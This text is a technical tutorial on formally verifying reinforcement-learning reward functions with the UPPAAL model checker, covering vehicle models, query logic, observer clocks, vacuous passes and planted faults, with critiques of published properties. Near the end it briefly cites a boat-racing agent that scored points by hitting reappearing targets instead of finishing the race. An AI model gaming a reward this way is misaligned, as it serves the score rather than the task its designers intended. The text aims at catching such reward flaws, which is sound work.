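UPPAAL can also over-approximate during its search, by merging sets of clock values into larger ones to save memory. According to UPPAAL's *Options Menu*, the tool may then report only that a property is "maybe satisfied". It can't give a similar warning about an unrealistic environment model because it has nothing to compare that model with, so the designer has to read the counterexample and decide whether the car could behave that way.

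Some models fall between free signals and full equations of motion. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* describes a model check of a behaviour planner, software that chooses a car's manoeuvres. Its environment model has a set of "free cars" around the controlled car and rules for how the traffic scene can develop. Free position signals can't answer a question such as "can the car reach its destination safely?", because they would let the car jump past every obstacle. Gu needed a model of the vehicle's motion to answer it.

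### Gu's vehicle model

Gu's work builds on a tool that Gu, Tan and colleagues (2024) present in *CommonUppRoad*. The tool connects UPPAAL to CommonRoad, an open-source toolset with almost 4,000 scenarios converted from real driving. It turns the roads, static obstacles and destination into constants, which don't increase the number of states. In the first version, the car could turn at only two speeds. Gu replaced these with a range of whole numbers, which the designer can make as fine as the search can handle.

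The car's position, velocity, acceleration and heading follow differential equations. Gu represents them with hybrid clocks and, as with the rewards, adds whole-number copies that the exhaustive search can use. The hybrid clocks track the car's actual state. The controller uses the copies, which it updates at each sensing time and treats as constant in between.

The function sense() performs the update. It converts the whole numbers to decimals, divides the sensing period into small steps and, at each step, updates the acceleration, heading, velocity and position in that order. It then converts the results back to whole numbers. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s on a straight road and accelerating at 2 m/s² moves 11 metres in one second. With two steps, the function uses speeds of 11 and 12 m/s for half a second each and gets 11.5 metres, while with ten steps it gets 11.1 metres.

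The conversion back to whole numbers can cause a larger error. If the model keeps one decimal digit and the car creeps forward 0.04 metres per sensing period, each update adds 0.04 and the conversion removes it. After 50 periods the car has moved two metres, but its position in the controller hasn't changed. With four digits, 0.04 becomes 400 and the model keeps it.

An ordinary UPPAAL integer only ranges from −32,768 to 32,767, however, so the largest number it can store at four decimal places is 3.2767. A position of 50 metres needs the value 500,000, which aborts the check unless the designer declares a wider range, up to about 2.1 billion. The exhaustive search may also ignore the temporary decimals inside sense(), so a designer who reuses this function should check a few of its results by hand.

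Gu also separates sensing from decision-making. A timer triggers a sensor reading every period, but triggers a new decision only after some of the readings. Deciding less often reduces the number of possible futures. With five actions to choose from, ten decisions allow 9,765,625 sequences, while five allow 3,125. Sensing less often, however, can miss dangerous events. If another car is 8 metres away at one reading, 2 metres away a moment later and 9 metres away at the next reading, neither reading captures the near miss. The agent would receive no penalty for it, because Gu's reward automaton evaluates safety from the positions at sensing times.

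### Three checks before learning

Gu proposes checking the vehicle model before any training. The first check estimates the probability that a hybrid clock and its whole-number copy will differ by more than a chosen threshold. UPPAAL simulates many runs up to a time limit and counts those in which the difference exceeds the threshold. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* explains that the result is a confidence interval for the probability, not a proof. If such a difference is too likely, Gu advises against running the other checks, because a path that is safe according to the copies may not be safe for the car.

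The second check asks whether a safe path exists:

E[] (¬collide ∧ ¬offroad)

Gu and colleagues had already run this query on ten CommonRoad scenarios, and all ten passed, although they had placed the cars close to their destinations to keep the models small. A pass is a weak guarantee, because standing still out of everyone's way counts as a safe path, and the search picks the most favourable behaviour for any other road user whose movements the model leaves open. Gu and colleagues compute a safety shield to guarantee safety whatever the other road users do.

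The third check asks whether a safe path reaches the destination:

E<> (¬collide ∧ ¬offroad ∧ goal)

This query is too weak unless a collision or a departure from the road ends the run. E<> needs only one state in which all three conditions hold, so a car that crashes and drives on would pass if the model no longer records a collision when the car reaches the goal. To rule this out, the designer can add a variable, "failed", which becomes true at the first collision or departure and stays true, and check E<> (goal ∧ ¬failed).

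Gu writes that training is pointless if the second or third check fails, because no safe solution exists. That is true for an agent that trains in the same model, but a real car might still have a safe path, because the model allows only certain actions, at certain times, within a time limit. Gu suggests adding actions, making decisions more often or extending the limit, and any of these can turn a failure into a pass.

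To show why accuracy matters, Gu deliberately made the model worse. In the test scenario, a car turns left at an intersection near a moving obstacle. A distance below a threshold TD counts as a collision, and a distance below 3·TD counts as unsafe. Gu computed a safety shield for each setting and then simulated 100 runs under it:

| Decimal digits | Sensing period (time units) | Distances below 3·TD |
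|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | None in 100 runs |

Either change alone let the car come too close. Gu used the third setting for the later experiments. The comparison supports the advice to test accuracy first, but it doesn't show that the shields failed. A shield against collisions has to keep the distance above TD, so it may allow distances between TD and 3·TD.

Gu also gives a query for this experiment that estimates the probability that the distance is at least 3·TD at some moment. A run with a near miss would satisfy it as long as the cars were far apart at any other time. The query should instead check for a distance below 3·TD at some moment. The evidence therefore comes from the plotted distances, and 100 runs without an unsafe distance are still compatible with a probability of about 3% per run that one occurs. In these simulations, UPPAAL also picks at random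 among the actions the shield allows, whereas a trained agent would favour particular actions and might meet the dangerous situations more often.

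## Turning requirements into properties a tool can check

A designer usually starts with a sentence such as "a car that strays far from its target speed should lose reward". UPPAAL needs this requirement as a formula, so she has to translate it, and she may change its meaning without noticing. Mallozzi and colleagues warn that writing such formulas is error-prone and takes mathematical expertise. One of their own published properties contains such a mistake.

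### The query language

UPPAAL accepts a simplified form of timed computation tree logic, or TCTL. The logic treats the possible futures of a system as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing can happen next. A query combines a state formula with an operator. The state formula is a condition on a single state, such as `reward < 0`, or `Car.Stuck`, which is true when the automaton Car is in its location Stuck. The operator determines which runs, and which states on them, have to satisfy the condition. There are five forms, shown here with the automaton for the stuck car:

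| Query | Meaning | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A[] p` | p holds in every reachable state | `A[] Car.Slow imply Car.c <= 3` | Holds |
| `E<> p` | Some run reaches a state where p holds | `E<> Car.Stuck` | Holds |
| `A<> p` | Every run reaches a state where p holds | `A<> Car.Stuck` | Fails, because the car may never slow down |
| `E[] p` | On some run, p holds throughout | `E[] Car.Moving` | Holds |
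| `p --> q` | Whenever p holds, every continuation reaches q | `Car.Slow --> (Car.Stuck or Car.Moving)` | Holds, thanks to the invariant on Slow |

A counterexample to an `A[]` query is a run that ends in a bad state. A counterexample to `A<> p` has to show that p never happens. According to David and Larsen's *More Features in UPPAAL*, it is either an infinite run, which the tool displays as a loop, or a run that ends in a deadlock, a state that no transition can ever leave.

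Most requirements on a reward take the `A[]` form. The inevitability forms rarely suit a model with free signals, because few outcomes are inevitable in such a model. For example, `A<> reward > 0` fails for any sensible driving reward because the environment can keep sending bad readings forever. Whether the car ever drives well enough to earn a positive reward depends on the policy, which doesn't exist before training.

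UPPAAL doesn't allow one operator inside another, apart from the combination built into `-->`. In *How to check a simple LTL formula in a TA* (2024), a thread on UPPAAL's user forum, someone had tried to check

`A[] ((automaton1.sensor1 <= 5) imply E<> (automaton1.sensor2 > 2))`

and received only a syntax error. Marius Mikučionis replied that UPPAAL doesn't support nested quantifiers and suggested `-->` instead. The replacement is a stronger requirement, however. The original asks whether the second reading can still rise above 2, while `-->` asks whether it must.

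A designer may want to know whether a car that has left the road can always earn a positive reward again, which would need `E<>` inside `A[]`. A query with `-->` fails if the environment can keep the car on the grass. A weaker but usable check is `E<> (was_off and reward > 0)`, where the flag `was_off` becomes true when the car first leaves the road. If this holds, at least one run recovers, though others may still reach a state from which the car can't recover.

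Parentheses also prevent a misreading of repeated `imply` operators. UPPAAL groups them from the left, so `p imply q imply r` means `(p imply q) imply r`, which requires r to be true even when p is false.

### Deadlines and observer clocks

The query `Car.Slow --> (Car.Stuck or Car.Moving)` has no time limit, so an automaton that waited an hour before penalising a stuck car would satisfy it. To express a deadline, David and Larsen add an observer, which is an extra automaton with its own clock `z`. The clock restarts when the triggering condition begins, and a variable `b` stays true until the response arrives. The deadline `t` then becomes an ordinary "always" property, `A[] (b imply z <= t)`, which they note takes less computation to check than an inevitability query. They use a similar clock to measure how long trains take to reach a shared bridge after approaching it. With six trains,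 this takes between 7 and 125 time units.

The penalty for being stuck should start after exactly three seconds of slow driving. A query that tests this with the reward automaton's own clock, c, can miss a timing error. Suppose the designer forgot to reset c on the edge into Slow. A car that slows down two seconds after the start then reaches Stuck only one second later, when c reaches 3. The query `A[] Car.Stuck imply Car.c >= 3` still holds, because it uses the same clock that should have been reset.

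An observer with two locations, Idle and Watching, avoids the problem. It moves to Watching and resets z when it receives "slow", and returns to Idle when it receives "fast". Both automata now need the same signals, so the channels have to be broadcast channels. If the edge into Stuck sets `stuck_reward` to −1 and the edge out of it sets the variable back to 0, the two halves of the requirement are:

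`A[] stuck_reward < 0 imply (Obs.Watching and Obs.z >= 3)`

`A[] (Obs.Watching and Obs.z > 3) imply stuck_reward < 0`

The first property fails if the penalty comes too early, as it does with the forgotten reset, when z is 1. The second fails if the penalty comes too late or never. Both refer to the reward rather than the location, so they also catch an automaton that reaches Stuck on time but has the wrong reward on the edge.

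When an observer watches a variable instead of a signal, David and Larsen advise making its transitions urgent, which means the observer must take them as soon as they become possible. An observer that reacts late measures the wrong interval and can raise false alarms.

### A catalogue of requirements

The catalogue below covers seven common requirements. "Issued" means that every reward automaton has finished processing the current reading. Entries marked "new" follow UPPAAL's documented rules but do not come from a publication.

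| Requirement | Property | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A reading above 20 earns a negative reward | `A[] (Issued and x > 20) imply reward < 0` | Mallozzi and colleagues, with "Issued" added |
| The reward stays between −10 and 10 | `A[] Issued imply (reward >= -10 and reward <= 10)` | Adapted from Mallozzi and colleagues |
| An unsafe step earns a negative total, whatever the other goals add | `A[] (Issued and !safe) imply total < 0` | Adapted from Gu |
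| A larger speed error never earns more | `A[] forall (e : int[0,99]) speedReward(e+1) <= speedReward(e)` | New |
| The penalty for being stuck starts after three seconds | The two observer properties above | Technique from David and Larsen; its use for rewards is new |
| Each step brings exactly one reward | `A[] Env.Check imply n == 1` | New |
| The reward automaton accepts every signal | `A[] !unread` | New |

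The sign property catches a flipped sign or a reversed comparison. It is the easiest entry to write and would be a suitable check for the sign error in the GPT-2 experiment.

The bounds catch a reward that accumulates by accident, for example because the programmer typed `+=` instead of `=`. Declaring the variable with the range −10 to 10 doesn't replace this check. The version of UPPAAL that Behrmann and colleagues described in 2006 discarded any state that broke a declared range, so the check could pass because the states with the bug were left out. Current versions abort the verification instead. The variable therefore needs a wider range than the requirement allows. A designer who doesn't yet know what limits to expect can query them. According to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries*, `sup` and `inf` return the largest and smallest values of an expression, and the newer `bounds` returns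 every separate interval. For a reward that should only ever be 1 or −1, `bounds{Issued}: reward` would reveal a stray 0.

The priority property catches weights that are reasonable individually but give the wrong result when combined. The earlier example of a car that hits something and still receives a reward of 6 would violate this property if "unsafe" includes collisions.

Monotonicity is harder to express because a state contains only one speed error, while the requirement compares two. A `forall` query can make the comparison if the reward comes from a function that UPPAAL can call with any error e. Suppose the function should return 5 for errors up to 10 km/h, −5 for errors above 10 and up to 20, and −20 for larger errors, but the programmer typed −2 instead of −20. A sign property still passes because every error above 10 km/h gets a negative reward. But a car that is 20 km/h off target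 can raise its reward from −5 to −2 by increasing its error, so the `forall` query fails at e = 20. The counterexample won't show this value because e exists only inside the query, so the designer may have to narrow the range of e to find it.

The one-reward property uses a counter, n. The environment sets n to 0 when it sends a reading, and every edge that assigns the reward adds 1. The environment then passes through a location called Check before it sends the next reading. If n is 2 there, one reading triggered two rewards. If n is 0, the variable still holds the old reward, which was the bug in the cleaning robot's code.

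The last entry detects signals that a reward automaton misses on a broadcast channel. The environment sets the flag `unread` to true when it sends a signal, and the reward automaton sets it to false on every receiving edge. The sender's update runs first, and according to UPPAAL's documentation, the tool evaluates properties only after the complete transition. The flag can therefore be true in a checked state only if the automaton missed the signal. Each reward automaton needs its own flag.

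A flag can't detect a signal that the environment was unable to send, and even a broadcast can be blocked. UPPAAL allows a transition only if the new state satisfies every invariant. With the forgotten reset, c passes 3 after three seconds of driving, and from then on the invariant on Slow prevents the environment from sending "slow" at all. `A[] not deadlock` won't reveal this as long as the environment can still send other signals. A reachability query will:

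`E<> (Obs.Watching and Obs.z == 0 and total_time > 10)`

Here `total_time` is a clock that never resets. The query tests whether a car can still slow down after ten seconds, and in the faulty model it can't.

### MoVEMo's speed property

Mallozzi and colleagues state their first driving requirement as follows: if the car deviates from its speed goal by more than 10 km/h, the reward for speed should be negative. Their formula is

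AG((Speed.goingStraight ∧ goalSpeedStraight − speedX > 10) ⇒ speedX_reward < 0)

With a goal of 100 km/h, a car at 85 gives a difference of 15, so the formula requires a negative reward. A car at 115 gives −15, which isn't greater than 10, so the formula requires nothing. The formula therefore covers only driving too slowly, although the sentence refers to any deviation.

Because of this gap, the check can miss a plausible bug. Suppose the designer intends the reward 10 − |100 − v| for a speed v, which is positive within 10 km/h of the goal and negative outside it. If she forgets the absolute value, the reward becomes 10 − (100 − v), or v − 90. Every speed below 90 still earns a negative reward, so the property passes. But at 180 km/h the car receives 90 instead of −70, and the reward keeps rising with speed.

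The two-sided version uses UPPAAL's built-in function for absolute values:

`A[] (Speed.GoingStraight and abs(goalSpeedStraight - speedX) > 10) imply speedX_reward < 0`

This still leaves out bends, where the car has a lower target speed, so the location Curve needs its own copy of the property with that target. The requirement also sets no condition on the reward for good driving, so a reward of −1 at every speed would satisfy it. Ruling that out requires a second property for speeds near the target, such as the one Mallozzi and colleagues wrote for the combined reward.

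Mallozzi and colleagues describe a speed reward based on the size of the error, which suggests that the MoVEMo car was penalised for driving too fast as well as too slowly. But if the absolute value had been missing from their model, checking this property would not have revealed the mistake.

### Gu's four queries

Gu checks the three-goal reward automaton, RA, with four queries. Three Boolean variables, safe, prog and comf, record whether the car currently meets each goal:

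`A[] !safe imply RA.S4`

`A[] (!prog && safe) imply RA.S3`

`A[] (!comf && prog && safe) imply RA.S2`

`A[] RA.S4 imply w1*iSa + w2*iCo + w3*iPr <= 0`

The first three queries require the automaton to be in the location that reduces the right reward: S4 (safety) if the car is too close to an obstacle, S3 (progress) if it is getting farther from its destination, and S2 (comfort) if it accelerates or turns too hard. Each condition after the first also requires the higher-ranked goals to be met, which encodes Gu's order of priority. No query covers a car that meets all three goals, so the automaton could stay in S2 after a sharp turn and keep reducing the comfort reward during smooth driving. A fifth query is worth adding to catch this: `A[] (safe && prog && comf) imply RA.S1`.

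These location queries don't test any reward values. If the designer had typed a rate of +1 for the safety reward in S4, the first query would still pass. The queries also depend on the definitions of the three variables, two of which differ from Gu's explanations.

- Gu defines prog as true when the distance to the goal has shrunk since the last period. The explanation says that the progress reward should fall if the distance grows. A car waiting at a junction keeps its distance unchanged, so the formula treats it as losing progress.
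- Gu defines comf as true when acceleration and turning speed are each below a set share of their maximum, for example 80%. Both values appear to be signed, since the car can turn either way. Hard braking or a sharp turn in the negative direction would then count as comfortable.

The second mistake is the same as the one in MoVEMo's speed property, and `abs` fixes it here too. With whole numbers, the condition on acceleration becomes `10*abs(iAcc) < 8*MA`, where MA is the maximum acceleration.

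The fourth query instead compares the sizes of the rewards, using their whole-number copies iSa, iCo and iPr and the weights w1 to w3. It requires that nothing can compensate for unsafe behaviour. As written, it is too strict for the automaton that Gu describes. After seven units of normal driving, all three running totals are 7. If the car then comes too close to an obstacle, the weighted sum on entering S4 is 7(w1 + w2 + w3), which is above zero for any positive weights. The query fails immediately unless the model resets the totals, and Gu doesn't describe a reset.

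A requirement on changes is closer to the intention. If the model stores the weighted sum from the previous reading as `prevTotal`, and the variable `wasS4` records whether the automaton was already in S4 at that time, the designer can check

`A[] (RA.S4 and wasS4) imply total < prevTotal`

The query checks that a car loses reward with every reading while it remains in danger. It also finds the bug in Gu's collision rule, which lets a crash raise a negative safety reward. It doesn't check the total reward for a whole episode.

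Gu reports that the queries were useful in practice. They exposed weights under which accumulated progress exceeded the punishment for unsafe situations, and they helped Gu choose the numbers in an ordinary reward function built for comparison:

rf = 10·safe + (5 + 100·goal)·prog + comf

Each variable is 1 or 0. Away from the destination, the best unsafe value is 5 + 1 = 6 and the worst safe value is 10, so safety outweighs the other two goals together. At the destination, an unsafe car that is making progress gets 106. Whether this is a bug depends on which situations the requirement compares. If it compares only cars that differ in safety and nothing else, the function satisfies it, because the safe car always gets 10 more. If the requirement is that no unsafe moment may earn more than a safe one, the function violates it. "Safety comes first" could mean either, so the designer has to choose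 one before writing the formula.

### Where requirements come from

Mallozzi and colleagues start with a goal model, borrowed from software engineering, which breaks a broad aim into smaller ones that individual components can achieve. "Drive well" might become "stay in the lane", "hold a speed" and "avoid damage". This readily produces requirements for single goals, but requirements about conflicts between goals are easier to miss because the breakdown separates the goals that conflict.

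A second source is a library of specification patterns, which are sentence templates with matching formulas. A designer fills in the blanks of "whenever [condition], [response] within [time]" instead of constructing the observer from scratch. Mallozzi and colleagues planned to add structured English and graphical notations for this purpose. A template for "deviates by more than" with the absolute value built in would have prevented the error in their speed property.

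The requirements come from domain knowledge. Gu took the goals of safety, progress and comfort from a review of reward functions for autonomous driving, and lists traffic rules as another objective. Traffic rules usually concern behaviour, so they have to be rewritten as statements about rewards. "The car must not leave the road", written as `A[] !offroad`, fails immediately in a model with free signals, because the environment can put the car anywhere. The corresponding requirement on the reward is that it is never positive when the car leaves the road.

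Checking can also reveal that the requirements conflict. Suppose one property requires a negative total reward for any step with new damage, and another requires a positive total for any step that crosses the finish line. If a car scrapes the wall as it crosses the line, no reward can satisfy both properties. UPPAAL will find a counterexample to one or the other, whatever numbers the designer tries, until she decides which property takes precedence.

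### Making the same mistake twice

The designer writes both the reward and the requirements. If she misunderstands the goal, she may put the same mistake into both, and the check will pass because they agree. For example, someone who thinks of the speed goal only as "don't be slow" could write both the reward v − 90 and the one-sided speed property, and UPPAAL would report success.

People can review a requirement more easily than a reward function. To predict the reward for a car at 180 km/h from the code, a reviewer has to follow guards, updates and weights through several automata, whereas she can judge the requirement by reading one line and trying a few values, including some on each side of the target. Someone who knows about driving but not programming can review the requirement when it is written in English. The benefit is greatest if the requirement's author works from the task and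 hasn't seen the reward code, because copying an expression such as `goal - speed` from the code also copies any mistakes in it.

Keeping properties short and having them reviewed lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The MoVEMo paper has five authors and prints the sentence and the formula for its speed property next to each other, yet the two differ. Separate authors can also share a wrong assumption. The researchers who trained the boat-racing agent all expected the score to reflect finishing the race, so a colleague with the same expectation would have approved "hitting a target earns points". A better reviewer would have been someone who had played the game long enough to notice that the targets reappear.

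## Running the check and judging the result

Once the designer has loaded the reward model, the environment model and the properties into UPPAAL, she can run the check with one click, but the result needs more care. If a property fails, UPPAAL returns a counterexample that she has to interpret. A property can also pass even though the tool never tested the reward it describes. Both results are easier to judge if she knows how the search works.

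### How zones cover every clock value

A car may slow down at any time, such as 4 or 4.0001 seconds into a run, so even the small automaton for a stuck car has infinitely many states. UPPAAL therefore groups clock values into zones. Bengtsson and Yi, in *Timed Automata*, define a zone as the set of all clock values that satisfy a list of constraints, each of which limits one clock or the difference between two clocks. For example, "c ≤ 3 and o ≤ c" defines a zone for the clocks c and o. A location l and a zone D form a symbolic state (l, D), which stands for every state with location l and clock values in D.

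Two rules produce new symbolic states from old ones:

- Time passes: (l, D) → (l, D↑ ∧ I(l)). D↑ contains every set of clock values that some delay can reach from D, and I(l) is the invariant of l.
- The automaton takes an edge: (l, D) → (l′, r(D ∧ g) ∧ I(l′)). The rule keeps the part of D that satisfies the guard g, resets the clocks in r to 0, and discards whatever breaks the invariant of l′.

The result is always another zone. UPPAAL stores it as a matrix with one row and one column for each clock, plus one of each for the constant 0, so two clocks need 9 entries and ten clocks need 121. Each entry is an upper limit on the difference between two clocks, or between a clock and 0. If c ≤ 3 and o − c ≤ 0, then o ≤ 3, and UPPAAL fills in such implied limits with a shortest-path algorithm. It can then check whether one zone contains another by comparing their matrices entry by entry.

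The search uses two lists, Waiting and Passed. UPPAAL takes a symbolic state from Waiting and stops with a counterexample if any of the state's clock values break the property. Otherwise, it checks whether a symbolic state in Passed already contains this one. If not, it adds the state to Passed and its successors to Waiting. If Waiting becomes empty, the property holds for every possible timing.

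### The penalty for a stuck car

In the stuck-car automaton, Stuck now costs −1 per step. Suppose the designer has kept the guard c ≥ 3 on the edge to Stuck but has forgotten both the reset of c and the invariant on Slow. The observer's clock, o, restarts when the car slows down. The property is that the penalty never starts early:

`A[] Car.Stuck imply o >= 3`

The requirement concerns the moment of entering Stuck. The property can cover the whole stay because o only grows while the car remains slow.

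UPPAAL computes the zones one step at a time. All clocks are at least 0:

| Symbolic state | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, after any delay | c = o | c = o |
| Slow, on entry | o = 0, any c | c = o = 0 |
| Slow, after any delay | c ≥ o | c = o |
| Stuck, on entry | c ≥ 3 and c ≥ o | c = o and c ≥ 3 |

Without the reset, the zone for Stuck includes values of o below 3, so the property fails. One run that shows this is

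(Moving, c = 0, o = 0) → (Moving, c = 4, o = 4) → (Slow, c = 4, o = 0) → (Stuck, c = 4, o = 0)

The car drives normally for four seconds and gets the penalty as soon as it slows down. The simulator that Behrmann and colleagues describe shows each step as a set of constraints, not specific times, so the designer may have to choose the four seconds herself.

With the reset in place, c and o are always equal, and no value in the zone for Stuck breaks the property. When the car speeds up again, the automaton returns to Moving with c = o, which the search has already covered. The search therefore ends after three symbolic states, not counting the zones on entry. These states cover every case, however many times the car slows down.

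The penalty could still come too late. The designer tests this with another property:

`A[] Car.Slow imply o <= 3`

The check fails because the zone for Slow has no upper limit. In the counterexample, the car moves slowly for ten seconds and the automaton never takes the edge to Stuck. Adding the invariant c ≤ 3 to Slow shrinks its zone to c = o ≤ 3. The automaton then enters Stuck when both clocks are exactly 3, and both properties hold.

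The order of the repairs can mislead the designer. If she adds the invariant first, the run in which the car slows down at four seconds disappears, but only because the invariant stops the car from slowing down that late. UPPAAL still finds a fault, since a car that slows down at exactly three seconds gets the penalty at once. In a larger model, she might not get a second counterexample as a warning. After each repair, she should confirm that the situation in the old counterexample can still occur, and then check all the properties again, because fixing one can break another.

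Mallozzi and colleagues report that their checks helped them fix mistakes in the driving rewards, but they don't publish a counterexample or say what the mistakes were.

### Why the search ends, and when it becomes too large

Suppose Stuck uses another clock, s, to issue its penalty once per second. The automaton resets s at each penalty, while o keeps running. The difference o − s is 3 on entry and grows by 1 with each penalty. Each value gives a new zone, so the search would never finish without some way of merging zones.

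Bengtsson and Yi describe the solution, which they call normalisation. The model and the property never compare o with a number larger than 3, so once o has passed 3, its exact value can't affect what happens next. The tool replaces every larger limit with "more than 3". The zones for o − s = 4, 5 and 6 then all become o − s > 3, so the second matches the first, which the search has already covered. Only finitely many zones are possible with limited constants, so the search has to end.

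Simple normalisation can produce a false alarm if a guard compares two clocks. In an example from Bengtsson and Yi, an automaton reaches a location with x − y > 2, and the next edge has the guard x < z + 1 and z < y + 1. The guard implies x − y < 2, so the automaton can never take the edge. But because the largest constant for x is 1, normalisation loosens x − y > 2 to x − y > 1, and the tool would wrongly report that the automaton can take the edge. Bengtsson and Yi's refined method avoids this by also tracking the clock differences that appear in guards.

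Normalisation applies only to clocks. In UPPAAL, each symbolic state has a single value for every whole-number variable. If the designer keeps a running total of the penalties, totals of −1, −2 and −3 belong to separate symbolic states even when the clocks behave identically, and the search continues until the total leaves its declared range.

Zones usually save a lot of work. The original theory of timed automata divided clock values into regions, small pieces within which each guard is either always true or always false. Two clocks with largest constants of 3 and 2 give 60 regions in each location. For a lamp with a single clock, Bengtsson and Yi count 8 states with zones and more than 50 with regions. In the worst case, though, zones can be as small as regions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of clocks and also rises with the size of the constants.

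Ordinary variables can cause the same explosion. Behrmann and colleagues model a puzzle in which each of n girls knows a secret and any two girls who phone each other share everything they know. The model has no clocks, but recording which girl knows which secrets takes n² yes-or-no values, which allow 65,536 combinations for four girls and about 34 million for five. Their first version took 0.6 seconds for four girls and 498 seconds for five, using about 3 gigabytes of memory, and they give no result for six. A simpler version, which treats each call as a single uninterrupted step and no longer stores who is calling whom, solved the puzzle for six girls in 37 seconds.

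A longer time span can increase computing time just as much. Gu reports that in the first version of the driving tool, the time to compute a safety shield grew exponentially as the maximum driving time grew linearly. Computing a shield requires an exhaustive search much like the one used to check a property.

The designer can often check parts of a reward model separately. A property about speed may need only the speed automaton and the signals it reads, as long as no other automaton changes the speed reward. She can also load each observer only for the properties that use it, since every observer adds a clock. Properties of the combined reward need all the automata at once, so those checks are the most likely to run out of memory.

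### Properties that pass without testing anything

When a property fails, the designer has a counterexample to examine, but most model checkers give her nothing comparable when it passes. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* describes a growing awareness among researchers that the system or the specification may contain an error even when the check succeeds.

A property can pass vacuously, because its condition never occurs in the model. For example, "whenever the reading is above 20, the reward is negative" is true of a model in which no reading exceeds 20. If the designer typed `int[0,20]` as the range of readings, the property passes even if the reward function gives +1,000 for a reading of 21.

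Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if made stricter. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi with extending the approach to more expressive ones. They write that vacuous passes often indicate problems in the model, its environment or the properties.

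Most reward properties have the form `A[] p imply q`, where p is a situation and q is a condition on the reward. The designer can make such a property stricter in two simple ways:

| Stricter version | Meaning if it also passes |
|---|---|
| Replace q with `false`, which gives `A[] not p` | The situation never occurs |
| Replace p with `true`, which gives `A[] q` | The reward meets the condition in every situation |

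If the property holds with `false` in place of q, it also holds with any other condition there, so we learn nothing about the reward from the pass. The other replacement can expose a different mistake. If "bad driving earns a negative reward" still passes without the words "bad driving", then good driving earns a negative reward as well.

In UPPAAL, the easiest test of whether a situation p is impossible is the query `E<> p`, which fails exactly when `A[] not p` passes. Behrmann and colleagues recommend such reachability queries as sanity checks during modelling. In a model of a communication protocol, for instance, they would first test whether the sender can send a message at all. If `E<> p` passes, UPPAAL can also produce a run that leads to p for the designer to inspect.

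One reachable case may not be enough to test a property well. If the model can produce a reading of 21, a property about readings above 20 isn't vacuous, but the check may still miss most of the higher readings from a sensor that goes up to 100. Separate queries for 21 and 100 would show whether the model can produce both.

Some vacuous passes are harmless. If a safety shield prevents all collisions, a property about the reward after a collision should pass vacuously. The designer should still record the property as untested, because it will matter if she later trains an agent without the shield.

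### MoVEMo's property for good driving

One of the two driving properties that Mallozzi and colleagues publish may be vacuous. In words, it requires the combined reward to be positive when the car is in the centre of the road, has no damage and is within 10 km/h of its target speed. The printed formula is

AG((TrackPos.centerRoad ∧ Speed.goingStraight ∧ Damage.no ∧ speederror < 10 ∧ goalSpeedStraight − speedX > 10) ⇒ combined_reward > 0)

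The paper doesn't define `speederror`, but the natural reading is the absolute difference between the car's speed and its target. With a target of 100 km/h, `speederror < 10` then requires a speed between 90 and 110, while the next condition, `goalSpeedStraight − speedX > 10`, requires a speed below 90. No car can meet both, so the property passes whatever the combined reward is, even if every car always receives −1,000.

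The same contradiction arises if `speederror` means the target minus the speed. If it means the speed minus the target, the two conditions are compatible, but they both hold at every speed below 90 km/h. The formula would then require a positive reward for a car standing still in the middle of the road, and it would not constrain the reward for a car driving at 100 km/h.

The extra condition could well be a misprint. It repeats a condition from the property printed just before it, as if someone had copied that formula and forgotten to delete a line. The formula also refers to `Damage.no`, but the text calls the two damage locations Damage and Normal, so the authors may have retyped the formula for publication instead of copying it from UPPAAL. In that case, the property they checked may have been correct. If the extra condition was also in the UPPAAL file, the check of this property was worthless.

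This is the only published driving property that concerns the combined reward, and the only one that requires any reward to be positive. Without it, even a constant reward of −1 would pass the check.

A reachability query would have settled the matter before the check:

`E<> (TrackPos.CenterRoad and Speed.GoingStraight and Damage.Normal and speederror < 10 and goalSpeedStraight - speedX > 10)`

This query fails if `speederror` is read in its natural sense. Deleting the last condition makes the situation reachable and makes the formula match the sentence. The designer can then check the corrected property to see whether the combined reward is positive for a car that drives well.

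### Deadlocks and refused inputs

A single wrong character in the stuck-car model can make several properties vacuous. Suppose the designer types the guard on the edge to Stuck as c > 3 instead of c ≥ 3, while the invariant on Slow remains c ≤ 3. The automaton has to leave Slow by the time c reaches 3 but can take the edge to Stuck only after that, so it never enters Stuck or issues a penalty.

Both timing properties still pass. The property about Stuck passes because the automaton never reaches Stuck, and the property about Slow passes because the invariant keeps the clock at or below 3. Properties that refer to the reward itself don't help either, since the penalty never occurs and so can't come too early, and a car in the model never stays slow for longer than three seconds.

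The query `A[] not deadlock` passes here too, because the environment can still send "fast". In effect, the reward model forces every slow car to speed up within three seconds. Only the failure of `E<> Car.Stuck` reveals the mistake.

The deadlock query is still worth running, especially after adding an invariant. Behrmann and colleagues give an example from Fischer's protocol, a method for letting several processes take turns using a shared resource. They add an invariant that limits the time a process can spend in the waiting location, to ensure that it eventually gets its turn. The property still fails because one process reaches its time limit when it is not allowed to move on, and the whole model deadlocks.

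A reward model can also block some inputs while continuing to run on others. To let a receiver accept or reject a value, Behrmann and colleagues put the condition in the invariant of the location the receiver enters, where it applies to the new value. For the small reward function with the threshold of 20, a designer might use this technique to draw a location Good with the invariant x ≤ 20 and a location Bad with the invariant x > 20. If she forgets the edge into Bad, the environment can't deliver a reading of 25, because the only possible transition would break the invariant of Good. The property that readings above 20 earn a negative reward still passes because no such reading can occur, and smaller readings keep the model running. The query `E<> x == 25` would fail and expose the missing edge.

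A short list of reachability queries covers most of these cases. It should include every location of every reward automaton and, for each signal, the smallest and largest values and the values on either side of each threshold. Behrmann and colleagues describe `verifyta`, a command-line version of UPPAAL that is convenient for large checks. The designer can store the queries with their expected answers and use `verifyta` to rerun them after every edit.

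### Planting faults on purpose

Reachability queries show that a situation can occur in the model. To find out whether the properties would detect a wrong reward in that situation, the designer can put a fault into a copy of the model and run the check. At least one property should fail.

For the stuck car, the correct model has the reset, the guard c ≥ 3, the invariant c ≤ 3 and a reward of −1 in Stuck. Each row below changes one of these:

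| Planted fault | `A[] Car.Stuck imply o >= 3` | `A[] Car.Slow imply o <= 3` | `E<> Car.Stuck` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No reset of c | Fails | Passes | Passes |
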